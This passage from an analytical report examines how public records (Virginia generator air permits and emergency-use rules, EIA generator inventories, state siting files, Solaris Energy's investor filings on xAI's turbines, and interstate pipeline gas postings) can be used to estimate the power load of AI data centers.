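For a whole fleet, the shared fuel cap matters more than the 500-hour limit. VA2's 51 diesel engines share an annual allowance of 685,325 gallons of fuel, which they would burn in about 70 hours at full output. Averaged over a year, that is little more than 1 MW of electricity from a 140 MW fleet. A cap this small is strong evidence that the engines are for backup.

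Some sites emit closer to their limits. VCU's researchers found that some data centers already emitted 30 percent or more of their permitted amount. VA2, which has turbines, emitted 47 percent of its permitted NOx and 69 percent of its permitted fine particles in 2025. DEQ published the VA2 figures to rebut a health study for the Piedmont Environmental Council, which used the site's full permitted amounts as its emissions. DEQ was right that this overstated the pollution, though for NOx the error was a factor of two, far smaller than it would have been at a typical grid-fed site.

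DEQ gets emission totals afterward, but nobody has to tell it when generators start. In January 2026, a federal order allowed the regional grid operator, PJM, to have data centers switch to backup power during a winter storm. Inside Climate News' *Data Centers in PJM Grid Can Rely Solely on Generators* reports that DEQ said it didn't know how many generators had run during the storm. The Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 154* (2026), introduced the same month, would have required data centers to disclose their use of emergency generators.

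### The dispute over emergency use

Federal and Virginia rules define emergency use differently. Virginia DEQ's *Emergency Generator Air Permit Guidelines* (2025) compares them:

| Reason for running | EPA's rule | Virginia's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency | No limit | Counts toward 500 hours a year for all purposes |
| Testing and maintenance | 100 hours a year | Counts toward the 500 hours |
| Other non-emergency use | 50 hours, which count toward the 100 | Not allowed |
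| Reducing demand in a grid emergency | Non-emergency use | Emergency use |

Virginia's limits apply to "Tier II" engines, which have no exhaust treatment and emit about 18 pounds of NOx per megawatt-hour. "Tier IV" engines have selective catalytic reduction (SCR) or similar controls and emit about a tenth as much. Virginia lets Tier IV engines run outside emergencies as long as the site stays within its annual emission limits. About 8,000 of the 9,000 generators in the December 2025 count were Tier II.

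An emergency in Virginia has to be "sudden and reasonably unforeseeable". In a memo of September 30, 2025, the state's Department of Environmental Quality proposed that an outage planned by a utility could sometimes qualify, for example when a data center gets 14 days' notice or less. The utilities plan over 100 transmission upgrades, many of which involve shutting off a line while crews work on it. The Piedmont Environmental Council's *Virginia Department of Environmental Quality Should Not Loosen Rules* (2025) warned that such outages could last for days or weeks.

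The Southern Environmental Law Center argued that planned outages don't fit the definition and that DEQ should change it only through a full rulemaking. A Chesapeake Bay Foundation lawyer said companies should plan ahead for outages they know about. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, supported the proposal because data centers need continuous power. DEQ added that every site would still have to comply with its emission limits.

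DEQ finalized the change in the last weeks of Governor Glenn Youngkin's term, according to Main, after more than 500 people had commented, most of them opposed. The change is now guidance document APG-578.

The opponents have the stronger argument about the wording, since an outage with two weeks' notice is hard to call sudden. DEQ's point about emission limits is true but doesn't fully address the health concern. Sites use so little of their annual allowance that a long outage could increase emissions many times over without exceeding permit limits, and neighbors would breathe most of the extra exhaust within a few days. A county supervisor told Inside Climate News that generators in Loudoun County ran for four or five days after a substation fire in summer 2025.

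The generators have rarely run for long so far. A 2024 study for the state legislature found that most operators had no more than two minor outages per site in two years, nearly all lasting one to five hours. In Axios' *New reports raise pollution questions about Virginia data centers*, the Data Center Coalition cites the study's finding that the generators contribute relatively little to regional air pollution.

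The Department of Energy has authorized PJM at least six times in 2026 to direct data centers to use their generators, according to Oil & Gas Watch, and the orders let them exceed their permit limits. Spotlight PA (2026) reported in July that PJM said it had not used this authority. If it does, generators could run for reasons unrelated to a data center's own supply or workload, which would make a year's emissions even harder to interpret.

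### Stricter controls from July 2026

Virginia tightened its rules for new diesel generators twice in early 2026. The Department of Environmental Quality's (DEQ) revised guidance APG-576, which took effect on April 9, makes Tier IV-level controls the presumed standard for both emergency and non-emergency engines at data centers. These controls are selective catalytic reduction for NOx, a catalyst for carbon monoxide and a filter for soot. The guidance covers applications that DEQ receives on or after July 1.

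House Bill 507 wrote similar controls into law, so DEQ can't make exceptions as it might have under its guidance. The Virginia Department of Planning and Budget's *State Fiscal Impact Statement* (2026) describes the bill as introduced, which would have required data centers to use energy storage for the first two hours of an emergency and allowed generators only after that. The enacted version, the Code of Virginia's *Permits for data centers; emission limits for certain engine-generator sets* (2026), has no storage requirement. For applications from July 1 onward, it forbids DEQ to issue a permit unless each generator's emission limit is at least as strict as a Tier IV-equivalent unit can meet.

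Developers hurried to apply before the deadline. Oil & Gas Watch obtained 19 applications from that spring through a public records request, for generators totaling 2.8 GW. Nearly two-thirds of the applications arrived in the last two weeks of June. Seven applications were for new campuses and 12 were for expansions. One expansion would add 187 generators at Vantage's VA3, across the road from VA2.

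| Project | Filed | Generators | Capacity | NOx requested, tons per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVAIO Digital, Appomattox County | April 9 | 280 | 840 MW | 96 |
| Google's Project Raspberry, Botetourt County | May 13 | 129 | 349 MW | 99 |
| Google's Project Skye, Chesterfield County | June 30 | 21, for one building | Not reported | Not reported |

AVAIO's 840 MW of generators would support roughly 340 to 620 MW of computing, by the method used for VA2. That would be a very large data center, but an application is weak evidence that anyone will build it at that size. AVAIO filed the day after the governor signed the law, and it had little to lose by requesting too many generators under the old rules.

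Google's Project Skye shows the opposite problem, because its application covers only one of the four buildings the campus could eventually have. The July deadline probably influenced both filing dates, so applications from spring 2026 are a less reliable guide than usual to when construction will start.

The requested tonnages give some indication of how much the generators might run. AVAIO and Google both asked for just under 100 tons of NOx, the threshold for a federal operating permit. At the Tier II rate, 99 tons would let Project Raspberry's generators run at full output for about 32 hours a year, close to the 33 hours in DEQ's sample testing schedule. AVAIO's 96 tons would cover only 13 hours at that rate, so it may have planned to install SCR anyway. Oil & Gas Watch's account is consistent with this, since it mentions only carbon monoxide and soot as pollutants that the new rules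 would have cut substantially at AVAIO's site.

Cleaner engines will make future permits harder to interpret. If VA2's diesel generators emitted a tenth as much NOx, the same tonnage limit would allow about 700 hours at full output instead of 70. Tier IV units may also run outside emergencies, so a diesel permit will be weaker evidence that the generators are only for backup. Main found an Amazon permit that allows 173 generators to burn up to ten million gallons a year. If they are the size of VA2's, that is enough to run each one at full output for about 300 hours.

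A tax could make permits a more accurate record of the generators data centers install. In June 2026, state senators proposed charging data centers for their permitted generator capacity, at $35 per kilowatt for Tier IV units, according to the Fredericksburg Free Press. Operators would have had a reason to give up permits for generators they didn't expect to install.

### Studies built on backup permits

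Researchers have used these permits to find data centers and estimate their size. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* lists state environmental permits, including Virginia's, among its main sources. There is no public queue of planned data centers to download, and developers often use holding companies to hide their identities, but virtually all data centers need generators.

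*Localized Air Pollution Impacts from Data Centers in Northern Virginia* (Pitt, Suen and Plisko 2026), the VCU study behind the 4 to 7 percent figure, mapped 138 data centers from DEQ's permits and compared their permitted emissions with the emissions DEQ had on record. Between 2015 and 2023, NOx emissions from the region's data centers rose 111 percent and particle emissions rose 139 percent. Generators mostly run for tests, so much of that growth probably comes from added generators, though a few long outages in one year could distort the comparison.

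The Washington Post commissioned an analysis from VCU and the University of Washington for *As data centers boom, Virginians breathe the exhaust of 10,000 diesel generators*. The analysis used permits and company emission filings through the end of 2024 for 132 data centers in Northern Virginia, and estimated that their exhaust causes at least three premature deaths a year. The Sierra Club assumed that every data center in the state emitted its full permitted amount, a total of nearly 13,000 tons of NOx, and estimated as many as 177 deaths. The studies cover different areas and may differ in other ways, but most of the gap is probably because one used actual emissions and the other used permitted emissions.

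Business Insider's *US Data Center Power Use Set to Jump 50%* (2026) used permits to estimate electricity use nationally. It found that 34 states had issued permits for 176 new data centers in 2025. If all data centers with permits through that year came online, they would use 224 to 359 terawatt-hours (billion kilowatt-hours) a year, an average load of 26 to 41 GW. The top of the range is 1.6 times the bottom, so the national total is almost as uncertain as the estimate for VA2.

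A simpler rule of thumb, based on the Better Data Center Project's national estimates, is that data centers' average load is a little over 40 percent of their diesel generator capacity. The project estimates that US data centers had 20 GW of diesel generators in 2018 and used 76 terawatt-hours of electricity, an average load of 8.7 GW, or 43 percent of generator capacity. For 2024 it estimates 55 GW of generators and about 200 terawatt-hours, an average load of 22.8 GW, or 41 percent. For VA2's emergency fleet, 41 percent would be 55 MW, within the 44 to 90 MW that VA2's turbines supplied. The ratio may look steadier than it is if the project derived its generator estimates from electricity use, and it applies only to generators that operators have installed.

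## Generator registrations, plant licences and company filings

EIA publishes a national list of electric generators, with the location, capacity and status of each one. But it requires reports only from plants connected to the grid, so a data center that makes all its own power may not have to report anything, leaving outsiders to piece the site together from permits, photographs and emails. Some states also license large power plants, and a few of the companies that lease turbines to data centers are publicly traded and must describe their contracts to investors.

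### Who must report to EIA

The annual report is called Form EIA-860. Under the form's current instructions from EIA, an existing plant must file if it meets two conditions:

1. Its generators have a total nameplate capacity of at least 1 MW.
2. The generators, or the facility they are in, are connected to the local or regional grid and can draw power from it or deliver power to it.

A planned gas plant must file if it expects to meet both conditions and to start within five years.

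The first condition excludes almost no data centers, because the threshold applies to the whole plant. Meta's 813 small generators in El Paso will count together, and if the site has a grid connection, Meta will have to list each one.

The second condition matters much more. A plant meets it if it can draw power from the grid, even if it sells none. Read literally, the rule would cover a gigawatt of turbines at a site that buys only a little electricity from the utility. But a site with no utility service is exempt, however large. EIA's *Supporting Statement for Electric Power Surveys* (2026) confirms that the survey is meant for grid-connected plants.

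Cleanview (2026) found only four projects running on-site plants in mid-2026, few enough to apply the rule to each. xAI's two data centers had most of the capacity, and the rest matches the combined capacity of Vantage's VA2 and Abilene.

| Site | Grid connection | Must the operator file? |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, Memphis | Yes | Yes |
| Longhorn, Abilene | Yes | Yes |
| VA2, Virginia | Still waiting for a full connection | Only if it already has some utility service |
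| Colossus 2 and its Southaven turbines | Probably some at the data center | Depends on whether the two locations count as one facility |

Southaven is the hard case because the turbines are in Mississippi and the data center is in Tennessee. EIA normally treats one continuous piece of property as one plant, ignoring public roads that cross it. It also says a facility can cover nearby but separate pieces of land, as a university might. If xAI's two properties count as one facility, a utility connection at the data center would be enough to require xAI to report the turbines. Otherwise, xAI would have to report them only if the Southaven property had its own connection.

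EIA also depends on operators to report their plants. Its staff otherwise find plants through industry publications and commercial data services. A plant missing from the inventory may be exempt, or its operator may not know about the form or may be ignoring it, and an outsider can't tell which from the inventory alone. The maximum penalty for not filing is $13,273 a day, less than Thomas's estimate of what half a megawatt of AI computing earns in a day.

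### What EIA publishes, and when

For a plant that does report, the inventory has facts that air permits often lack. The operator must give the plant's coordinates, the owner of the power lines it connects to, and the voltage of the connection. The operator of a gas plant must also name the pipeline or local gas company that supplies it, so a researcher knows whose delivery records to search. EIA lists each generator separately, in different tables for operable, proposed and retired units.

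The operator also chooses an industry code. A search for the data processing and hosting code could find some data centers. But a subsidiary that exists only to make electricity might reasonably choose the power generation code, and the search would miss it.

EIA withholds construction costs and each generator's tested heat rate, but you can calculate an average heat rate for some plants from a related form, EIA-923, on which plants report how much electricity they made and how much fuel they burned. Dividing the fuel by the electricity gives the average heat rate. Dividing a year's electricity by 8,760 hours gives the average output, so a plant that made 876,000 megawatt-hours averaged 100 MW.

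Form EIA-923 would be the best public measure of how hard an on-site plant runs, since EPA's hourly database generally leaves out plants that sell no power. But EIA applies the same size and grid conditions to it as to Form EIA-860 and draws its list of plants from that form, so an operator missing from one will usually be missing from both. Of about 14,700 plants on the list, roughly 3,600 report monthly and the rest report once a year.

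The annual inventory is slow to record new turbines. Operators file in January and February, describing their equipment as of December 31. EIA (2026) released preliminary 2025 data on June 9, 2026, and scheduled the final version for September. A turbine that arrived at Southaven on August 1, 2025, could not have appeared until ten months later. A turbine that starts in January may take about 17 months to appear, and one that is installed and removed between two year-ends may never be listed as operating.

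The monthly version comes out much faster. EIA's *Preliminary Monthly Electric Generator Inventory* (2026) came out on August 26 with data for July. At that pace, the turbines xAI added in spring 2026 could have been in a public table by about the end of June, but reporters and lawyers were still finding some of them in July.

EIA sends the monthly form only to operators already in its annual survey, mainly those expecting to start or retire a generator within 12 months. About 500 companies receive it in a typical month. This works well for a utility that plans a plant years ahead but poorly for a company that can bring in turbines on trailers within weeks. Even conventional plants can be missing from the inventory until they are running. SynMax, which sells its own monitoring of power plants, found 160 MW of plants in one month's inventory that were already running when they first appeared,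 including a 113 MW solar plant in West Virginia, the largest of them.

EIA also corrects its monthly figures without announcing or explaining the changes. Anyone using them to date a facility should save each month's file, because a later version may have a different start date or capacity.

### EIA's search for backup generators

Most diesel backup fleets meet the grid condition, because most data centers have a utility connection. Under the rules, operators should already be reporting these engines, except for black-start units such as the two at VA2.

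In practice the inventory has large gaps. EIA's *Agency Information Collection Proposed Extension* (2026) acknowledges that operators report many backup generators inconsistently or not at all. To find them, EIA created another survey, Form EIA-860S, which goes to 56 government air permit offices covering the 50 states, the District of Columbia and five territories.

EIA sent its first requests to state and local agencies on February 9, 2026, according to the Maine Attorney General (2026), writing with other states' attorneys general. EIA sought emergency clearance two days later, and the White House budget office, which must approve federal surveys, granted it on February 12. That approval ran to the end of August, and EIA asked for another three years.

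EIA wants the permit records mainly to complete its list of who should file Form EIA-860. It estimates that each office will need five hours a year to provide them. Virginia could send its existing list of data center permits in minutes, but five hours wouldn't be enough to copy the engine ratings from the permits. EIA would still have to get the megawatts from the operators.

EIA, the government's energy statistics agency, used air permits to find generators it had missed. Permit offices know about generators earlier because operators need their approval before installing the engines, while EIA hears about them afterward. But the new survey can't cover equipment that never had a permit, such as Southaven's temporary turbines.

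### State siting approvals and self-generator registers

Some states require a developer to get approval for the power plant itself, separately from its air permit. In Ohio, the Power Siting Board must certify plants of 50 MW or more, including plants that serve a single customer. The board reviewed two 200 MW gas plants for Meta's campus in New Albany under the names Socrates South and Socrates North. The applicant was Will-Power OH, LLC, a subsidiary of the pipeline company Williams.

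An Ohio siting file covers matters an air agency has little reason to ask about, such as site layout, construction schedule, noise, and the plant's electrical connections. The schedule and connections are the most useful to someone tracking an AI facility. A power line running only to the neighboring data center is good evidence of who will use the power, even if the applicant's name is unfamiliar. The file describes a plan, and the board's approval doesn't oblige anyone to build the plant.

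A siting licence can also show that temporary equipment has become permanent. California's Energy Commission licenses large thermal power plants, and in 2021 it certified two TM2500 turbines to run temporarily at an existing plant during a power emergency. Qiang and colleagues report that the commission brought them under the plant's regular licence in 2026. The licence requires SCR and limits their NOx to 2.5 ppm in normal operation. Turbines of the same model at Southaven use water injection and have no such licence.

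Texas doesn't require siting approval for a gas plant, but its Public Utility Commission keeps a register of power generation companies and self-generators (owners who make electricity for their own use). A register entry can link an owner's name to a generating facility. Registration involves no prior review of the project, so the entry is much less detailed than an Ohio siting file.

Mississippi's utility regulator certifies plants that supply electricity to the public, but a company that generates only for itself doesn't need a certificate. The Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality (MDEQ), which issues air permits, was therefore the main state office with a file on xAI's turbines. When MDEQ decided that the turbines were mobile, there was no siting file to use instead.

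### What Solaris tells investors

Solaris Energy Infrastructure, a Houston company listed on the New York Stock Exchange, began by supplying equipment to the oil and gas industry and now also leases gas turbines. xAI is its largest power customer, although Solaris doesn't use the name when it describes its business in its annual report. In Solaris Energy Infrastructure's *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual report for 2025, investors can learn the following:

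- Solaris agreed in 2025 to provide up to about 900 MW for the customer's data center.
- The contract has an initial term of seven years, and Solaris expected revenue under it to begin in 2026.
- The two companies formed a joint venture, Stateline Power, LLC. Solaris owns 50.1 percent and the customer 49.9 percent.
- The same customer provided 88 percent of the revenue of Solaris's power business in 2025, and 96 percent in 2024.
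- Solaris has storage yards in Southaven and Memphis.

US accounting rules require a company to disclose that it depends heavily on one customer, but not to name the customer. Here the yards strongly suggest who the customer is, and an earlier announcement confirms it. On July 23, 2025, Solaris Energy Infrastructure (2025) named the owner of the other 49.9 percent as CTC Property LLC, the name of the xAI affiliate on the Colossus 1 air permit. By February 2026, Solaris Energy Infrastructure (2026) was referring only to its "partner", though it had become more specific about the purpose, changing "a data center" to "an artificial intelligence data center".

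The July announcement came nine days before the first turbine reached Southaven. An investor who read it could have known that an xAI affiliate was arranging about 900 MW of generation before MDEQ knew how many turbines to expect. The announcement also called this generation "primary power", which an outsider would have had to infer from an air permit. It identified the site only as a data center, so a reader would have needed other records to locate it.

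### Contracted, delivered and earning capacity

Three of Solaris's capacity figures are close to 900 MW and easy to confuse. The Stateline contract is for about 900 MW. An article in the trade publication The Energy Mag, *Solaris Energy Infrastructure Signs 600 MW Power Contract, Raises 2026 Guidance* (2026), reports that an average of about 910 MW was earning revenue from all customers in the first quarter of 2026. It also reports that Solaris had recently added 900 MW, bringing its fleet to 3,100 MW "pro forma", more than three times the capacity earning revenue that quarter. The pro forma total includes equipment still to come.

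Solaris Energy Infrastructure's *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note to its 2025 accounts, lists $851.9 million in outstanding equipment orders at the end of the year, including $304.1 million for Stateline. Part of the 900 MW was therefore still on order when Solaris described the contract in its annual report. Solaris could cancel the orders if it paid penalties.

The capacity earning revenue is the best of these figures for estimating what is in service. It rose 17 percent in the first quarter of 2026, so it must have been about 780 MW in the last quarter of 2025. If xAI's share of capacity matched its 88 percent share of revenue in 2025, xAI was paying for about 680 MW. The 15 turbines in the Colossus 1 permit and the first 18 at Southaven had a nameplate capacity of about 650 MW. The two figures may be close partly by luck, since an annual revenue share is only a rough guide to one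 quarter's capacity, but they come from quite different records.

The same approach gives an estimate of the capacity earning revenue in the second quarter of 2026. The Energy Mag's *Solaris Energy Infrastructure Reports $219 Million Revenue for Q2 2026* (2026) puts the power business's revenue at $158 million, up 23 percent from the first quarter. First-quarter revenue was therefore about $128 million, or $141,000 per megawatt earning revenue. At that rate, second-quarter revenue would correspond to about 1,120 MW across all customers.

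Southaven alone had about 1,500 MW of turbines in May. Either xAI was getting some of them from a supplier other than Solaris, or some were on site without earning Solaris its usual rent. The first seems more likely, given how fast the fleet grew. An upper limit on xAI's capacity based on Solaris's accounts would have been too low.

The lease price is about $565,000 per megawatt per year, roughly 5 percent of what Thomas estimates a megawatt of AI computing earns. At that price, xAI could afford to lease many more turbines than it needed at any moment, so leased capacity is a poor measure of load.

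### Contract length and redeployment

The seven-year term is better evidence of xAI's intentions than the twelve-month limit in Mississippi's letter. A company that expected to need turbines only until it got a utility connection would be unlikely to commit for that long or to buy half of the venture that owns them. But the contract is for capacity, so any particular turbine could leave Southaven before the seven years are up.

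Qiang and colleagues cite the annual report as showing that Solaris has exclusive rights, with some conditions, to manage and redeploy the joint venture's equipment. They also cite Solaris's report for the second quarter of 2026 as showing that it depreciates its turbines (spreads their cost in its accounts) over 25 years. A turbine could therefore spend a year at Southaven and more than two decades elsewhere.

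South Australia's government installed nine TM2500 turbines in 2017 as an emergency power plant. It later leased them for 25 years to private operators, who had moved them to two other power stations by 2022. Someone adding up turbines from permits or photographs from different years could count a relocated turbine twice.

Solaris's other contracts are longer. In early 2026 it agreed to supply more than 500 MW to an affiliate of an unnamed global technology company that it describes as a leader in AI computing. The initial term is ten years, starting in 2027. The deal appears to be the February agreement that The Energy Mag calls "Hatchbo". By the second quarter, Solaris had expanded it to a complete 660 MW power plant with batteries and controls designed for AI workloads, and an extension could bring the term to 18 years.

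The expansion shows how quickly an annual report can go out of date. A reader who relied on the 10-K would have thought the plant's capacity was "over 500 MW" until at least the next quarterly results. A large listed company has 60 days after its financial year ends to file an annual report and 40 days after a quarter ends to file a quarterly report. It must report some major agreements within four business days, but the lessor itself first decides whether a contract is important enough to report.

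### Private lessors and turbine owners

Solaris is unusual in having to publish any of this. It says in its 10-K that most companies in its business are privately held, and private lessors have no general duty to disclose their contracts. An outsider may therefore learn a lot about one turbine supplier at a site and nothing about another. There is also no lessor to disclose a contract when a data center company buys turbines outright.

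xAI was itself private when it formed the Stateline venture, so it had no shareholders' report in which to describe its half. Its merger with SpaceX put the turbines inside a much larger business that also builds rockets and satellites. Accounting rules don't generally require a company to break out the equipment at each location. They allow it to combine many leases into one total and to report purchase commitments in the same way, unless a particular deal is important enough to describe separately. A large purchase commitment in SpaceX's accounts would be evidence of turbines only if the company identified what it was buying. Even then, an investor would need the supplier's delivery dates and a site record to know when the power became available to Colossus 2.

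## Pipeline contracts and gas delivery postings

Gas records are the closest thing to a utility meter at a site that makes its own power, because a turbine burns gas only when it runs, while lease payments are due either way. How much of these records outsiders can see depends mostly on who owns the last stretch of pipe. Interstate pipeline companies must publish their customers' contracts and the gas they schedule to each delivery point. Pipeline companies that operate within one state and city gas utilities publish much less.

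### The records at each step

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate pipelines under the Natural Gas Act of 1938. Section 284.13 of its regulations, reproduced in eCFR's *Reporting requirements for interstate pipelines*, sets out what these pipelines must publish. In the table, a shipper is whoever holds the right to move gas through the pipeline, and a delivery point is a place where gas leaves the pipeline.

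| Record | Rule | When the pipeline must provide it | Main fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction certificate | Natural Gas Act, section 7 | Before construction | Route, pipe size, daily capacity, planned start |
| List of delivery points | 284.13(f) | At all times | Name, code and location of each point; date it became active |
| Contract posting | 284.13(b) | By the shipper's first request to move gas under the contract | Shipper, rate, duration, delivery points, quantity |
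| Scheduled quantities | 284.13(d) | Whenever the pipeline schedules gas | Design capacity of each point; amount scheduled there |
| Bypass notice | 284.13(e) | Within 30 days after deliveries begin | Statement that the pipeline has told the local gas utility and its regulator |
| Index of customers | 284.13(c) | First business day of each quarter | Shipper, start and end dates, maximum daily quantity, delivery points, any agent |

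The certificate is the earliest public sign that a pipeline will supply a site, but a short connection may not need its own certificate. FERC lets pipelines build many small connections under a "blanket" certificate they already hold. In that case, the first public sign may be a new entry in the list of delivery points.

The most important contract is for firm transportation, in which the pipeline commits to carrying up to a set amount of gas every day. The pipeline has to post the contract before the first gas moves, but only has to keep the posting up for 90 days. After that, an outsider has to rely on the quarterly index of customers, which covers the contracts in force on the first day of the quarter. A contract that starts on January 2 therefore won't appear until April. The index leaves out temporary transfers of capacity between shippers, which pipelines post separately.

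Energy Transfer's *MRT Index of Customers* (2026) is a typical example. Each row lists one contract's shipper, dates, days until expiration and maximum daily quantity in dekatherms. One dekatherm equals one MMBtu.

PipeRiv's *Texas Gas Transmission Operationally Available Capacity*, a private copy of one pipeline's daily postings, lists design capacity (DC), operating capacity (OPC), total scheduled quantity (TSQ) and the capacity still available (OAC). One storage point had an operating capacity of 256,033, of which customers had scheduled 177,887, leaving 78,146. TSQ is the most useful column for tracking a data center because it shows how much gas customers have scheduled.

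### Converting gas into megawatts

A generator with a heat rate of 9,500 Btu per kilowatt-hour burns 9.5 MMBtu to make one megawatt-hour. Over a day, each megawatt takes 24 times as much, or 228 MMBtu. In general:

megawatts = MMBtu per day × 1,000 ÷ (24 × heat rate in Btu per kWh)

A plant that makes 1,000 MW all day at this heat rate needs 228,000 MMBtu of gas. The formula gives average output over the day, so a 400 MW plant that runs for 12 hours looks the same as a 200 MW plant that runs for 24.

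The type of generator makes a large difference. At EIA's average heat rates for 2015, 100,000 MMBtu a day would support these outputs:

| Generator | Heat rate, Btu per kWh | Average output |
|---|---|---|
| Combined-cycle plant | 7,655 | 544 MW |
| Gas-burning piston engine | 9,322 | 447 MW |
| Gas turbine | 11,302 | 369 MW |

How the manufacturer measured the heat rate also matters. US gas contracts use the fuel's higher heating value, which includes the heat that water vapor in the exhaust would release if it condensed. Turbine manufacturers often use the lower heating value, which excludes this heat and makes their turbines look about 10 percent more efficient.

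Qiang and colleagues found that the consultant's sheet for Southaven gave several versions of the TM2500 a heat rate of 8,350 Btu per kilowatt-hour without saying whether it used the lower or higher heating value. If it used the lower, the comparable figure for a gas contract is about 9,250. Two TM2500s in California averaged 10,200 in a contractor's tests. A site taking 200,000 MMBtu of gas a day would generate 998, 901 or 817 MW at these three heat rates.

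### Contracted quantities and scheduled deliveries

A firm contract's maximum daily quantity is the most gas the shipper may take in a day, and most shippers take less on most days. A data center that depends on one pipeline needs enough capacity for its busiest day, and it may also reserve capacity for buildings it hasn't finished. It generally pays for the capacity it reserves, whether or not it uses it.

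A gas-fired backup plant would best show the difference between reserved pipeline capacity and gas burned. To be sure of running 700 MW through a day-long outage, at 9,500 Btu per kilowatt-hour, its owner would have to reserve about 160,000 MMBtu a day. The plant would burn almost nothing on an ordinary day, so a load estimate based on the contract would be wrong by hundreds of megawatts.

A site can use more gas than the contract covers. It can take gas under a separate interruptible contract, which the pipeline may cut off when it is short of space, or buy gas from another shipper that delivers to the same point.

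Scheduled quantities are much closer to actual use. The shipper tells the pipeline how much gas it wants to move, and the pipeline confirms what it can carry and posts the result on its website. A shipper that regularly schedules more than it burns has to settle the difference with the pipeline, so it has a reason to schedule roughly what it will use. The first day gas is scheduled to a new delivery point is also a good estimate of when activity started there, though the gas may only be for testing.

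Scheduled volumes can differ from the amount of gas actually taken. An operator may schedule the same round number every day and correct the difference later, which would make its load look steadier than it is. Some customers have "no-notice" service and can take gas without scheduling it. Pipelines have to post an estimate of those volumes within three days and update it after the month ends. Daily totals also don't show how output changed within the day, so they would miss the abrupt swings that AI work causes.

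### Southaven's gas contract

Southaven's turbines get their gas from Texas Gas Transmission, which Boardwalk's *Texas Gas Transmission, LLC* describes as an interstate pipeline of more than 6,000 miles. The site is a good test because FERC's posting rules apply to that pipeline. Qiang and colleagues found in the pipeline's index for the fourth quarter of 2026 that the site's operator, MZX Tech, holds transportation rights through 2035. The contracted capacity at the site's delivery point rose on May 7, 2026.

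That was near the end of xAI's spring expansion, which brought the fleet to about 1.5 GW. Texas Gas had to post the change by the time MZX first asked to use the extra capacity. Anyone who missed that posting could have checked the next index, due on July 1, two weeks before Reuters raised the public total to 59 turbines. A larger gas contract would have been a good reason to fly over the site again, although it couldn't have shown how many turbines had arrived.

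The 2035 date is better evidence of xAI's plans than the turbines' retirement dates are. The last temporary turbine must stop by July 2027, about eight years before the gas rights expire. A long contract makes sense for the permanent plant, which would burn about 298,000 MMBtu a day at its full 1,240 MW and a heat rate of 10,000 Btu/kWh. The contract doesn't prove that MZX will burn gas there until 2035, because it could transfer the capacity to another shipper if its plans changed. But a company that expected to leave in a year or two probably wouldn't have signed such a long contract.

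### Southaven's scheduled deliveries

A 1.5 GW fleet running at full output and burning 11,000 Btu per kilowatt-hour would use 396,000 MMBtu a day. The scheduled deliveries suggest the site used about half that, even after the fleet had grown further.

Qiang and colleagues used the daily quantities from July 13 to September 30, 2026, to estimate pollution, and arrived at 181 to 309 kilograms of NOx an hour. The gas behind this estimate can be recovered approximately by reversing the calculation:

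1. At the low end, they assumed that turbines without SCR emit 0.355 kilograms per megawatt-hour and burn 13 MMBtu to generate it, or about 0.027 kilograms per MMBtu.
2. At the high end, they assumed 0.384 kilograms and 9 MMBtu, or about 0.043 kilograms per MMBtu.
3. The turbines with SCR would burn roughly a fifth of the gas and emit very little. Including them lowers the averages for the whole fleet to about 0.0235 and 0.034.
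4. Dividing 181 and 309 kilograms an hour by these averages, and multiplying by 24, gives about 185,000 and 218,000 MMBtu a day.

These estimates of the lowest and highest monthly averages depend somewhat on how the fuel divides between the two groups of turbines. At heat rates of 10,000 to 11,000, they correspond to an average output of about 700 to 900 MW. The combined capacity of the turbines on the site averaged about 1.7 GW in August and September, so they were producing roughly 40 to 55 percent of their theoretical maximum.

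This is a prime power plant, since a backup plant would have used far less gas. It has a lot of spare capacity, so treating its nameplate capacity as the load would overstate the load by about a factor of two.

Qiang and colleagues calculated that the fleet burned 144,000 to 193,000 MMBtu a day, based on the hours that xAI's consultant reported for each turbine in the June operating log. The log doesn't give output, so they assumed that running turbines averaged 80 percent of their capacity. The pipeline's figures are for later months, when the fleet was larger, but they are close enough to the June estimate to make that assumption plausible. Converting the June fuel range back into megawatts would be circular, because the range already depends on an assumed output.

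The delivery point measures gas for the site where the permanent plant is being built. If the plant's turbines take gas from the same point, the postings will combine deliveries to the existing and permanent fleets during the changeover. A drop in deliveries could mean either less computing or more efficient turbines, and only the heat rates would help distinguish these causes.

### Announced supply deals

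Gas companies often announce contracts with data centers, sometimes years before any gas flows. The announcements usually give a daily quantity, and sometimes the power plant's size, so they are easy to check against the formula.

In February 2025, Energy Transfer agreed to supply up to 450,000 MMBtu of gas a day to a campus that CloudBurst Data Centers planned near San Marcos, Texas, according to Bloomberg's *Energy Transfer to Supply Natural Gas to AI Data Center in Texas* (2025). The full amount could continuously run about 1,970 MW of generation at 9,500 Btu per kilowatt-hour, 1,660 MW with average gas turbines, or 2,450 MW with average combined-cycle plants.

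This figure is the maximum planned supply. Argus Media's *Energy Transfer to supply gas to planned data center* (2025) gave the quantity as about 450 million cubic feet, or roughly 464,000 MMBtu, so the two reports agree to within rounding. Argus also reported that the deal would last at least ten years and that the campus was due to open in the third quarter of 2026. But the deal depended on CloudBurst's final investment decision, which the company hadn't yet made.

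Energy Transfer's agreement with Oracle is a better check because figures for both gas and power are available. Argus Media's *Energy Transfer to supply gas for Oracle AI* (2025) reports that the agreement covers about 900 million cubic feet of gas a day for three data centers. It also reports that VoltaGrid, a power company, was to deploy 2.3 GW of generation for Oracle with Energy Transfer's support.

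The gas volume and the generating capacity don't match. Nine hundred million cubic feet of gas a day contains about 928,000 MMBtu, enough for 4,070 MW of generators at a heat rate of 9,500 Btu per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, 2.3 GW would need only 524,000 MMBtu a day. Generators totaling 2.3 GW would burn all the gas only if their heat rate were about 16,800 Btu per kilowatt-hour. That is an efficiency of 20 percent, much lower than modern generators achieve.

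The most likely explanation is that the figures cover different things. The gas is for three data centers, and VoltaGrid may not be supplying all their power. Oracle may also have reserved gas for later expansion. Either way, anyone who had only the gas figure would have overestimated the size of VoltaGrid's plant by more than three-quarters.

Two other deals give quantities of quite different kinds:

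| Deal | Gas, MMBtu per day | Average output at 9,500 Btu per kWh | What the quantity means |
|---|---|---|---|
| CloudBurst, Texas | 450,000 | 1,970 MW | Most that Energy Transfer will supply |
| Oracle, three sites | About 928,000 | 4,070 MW | Approximate supply for all three |
| Prime Data Centers, Pennsylvania | Over 100,000 | Over 440 MW | Demand that Prime expects within three to five years |
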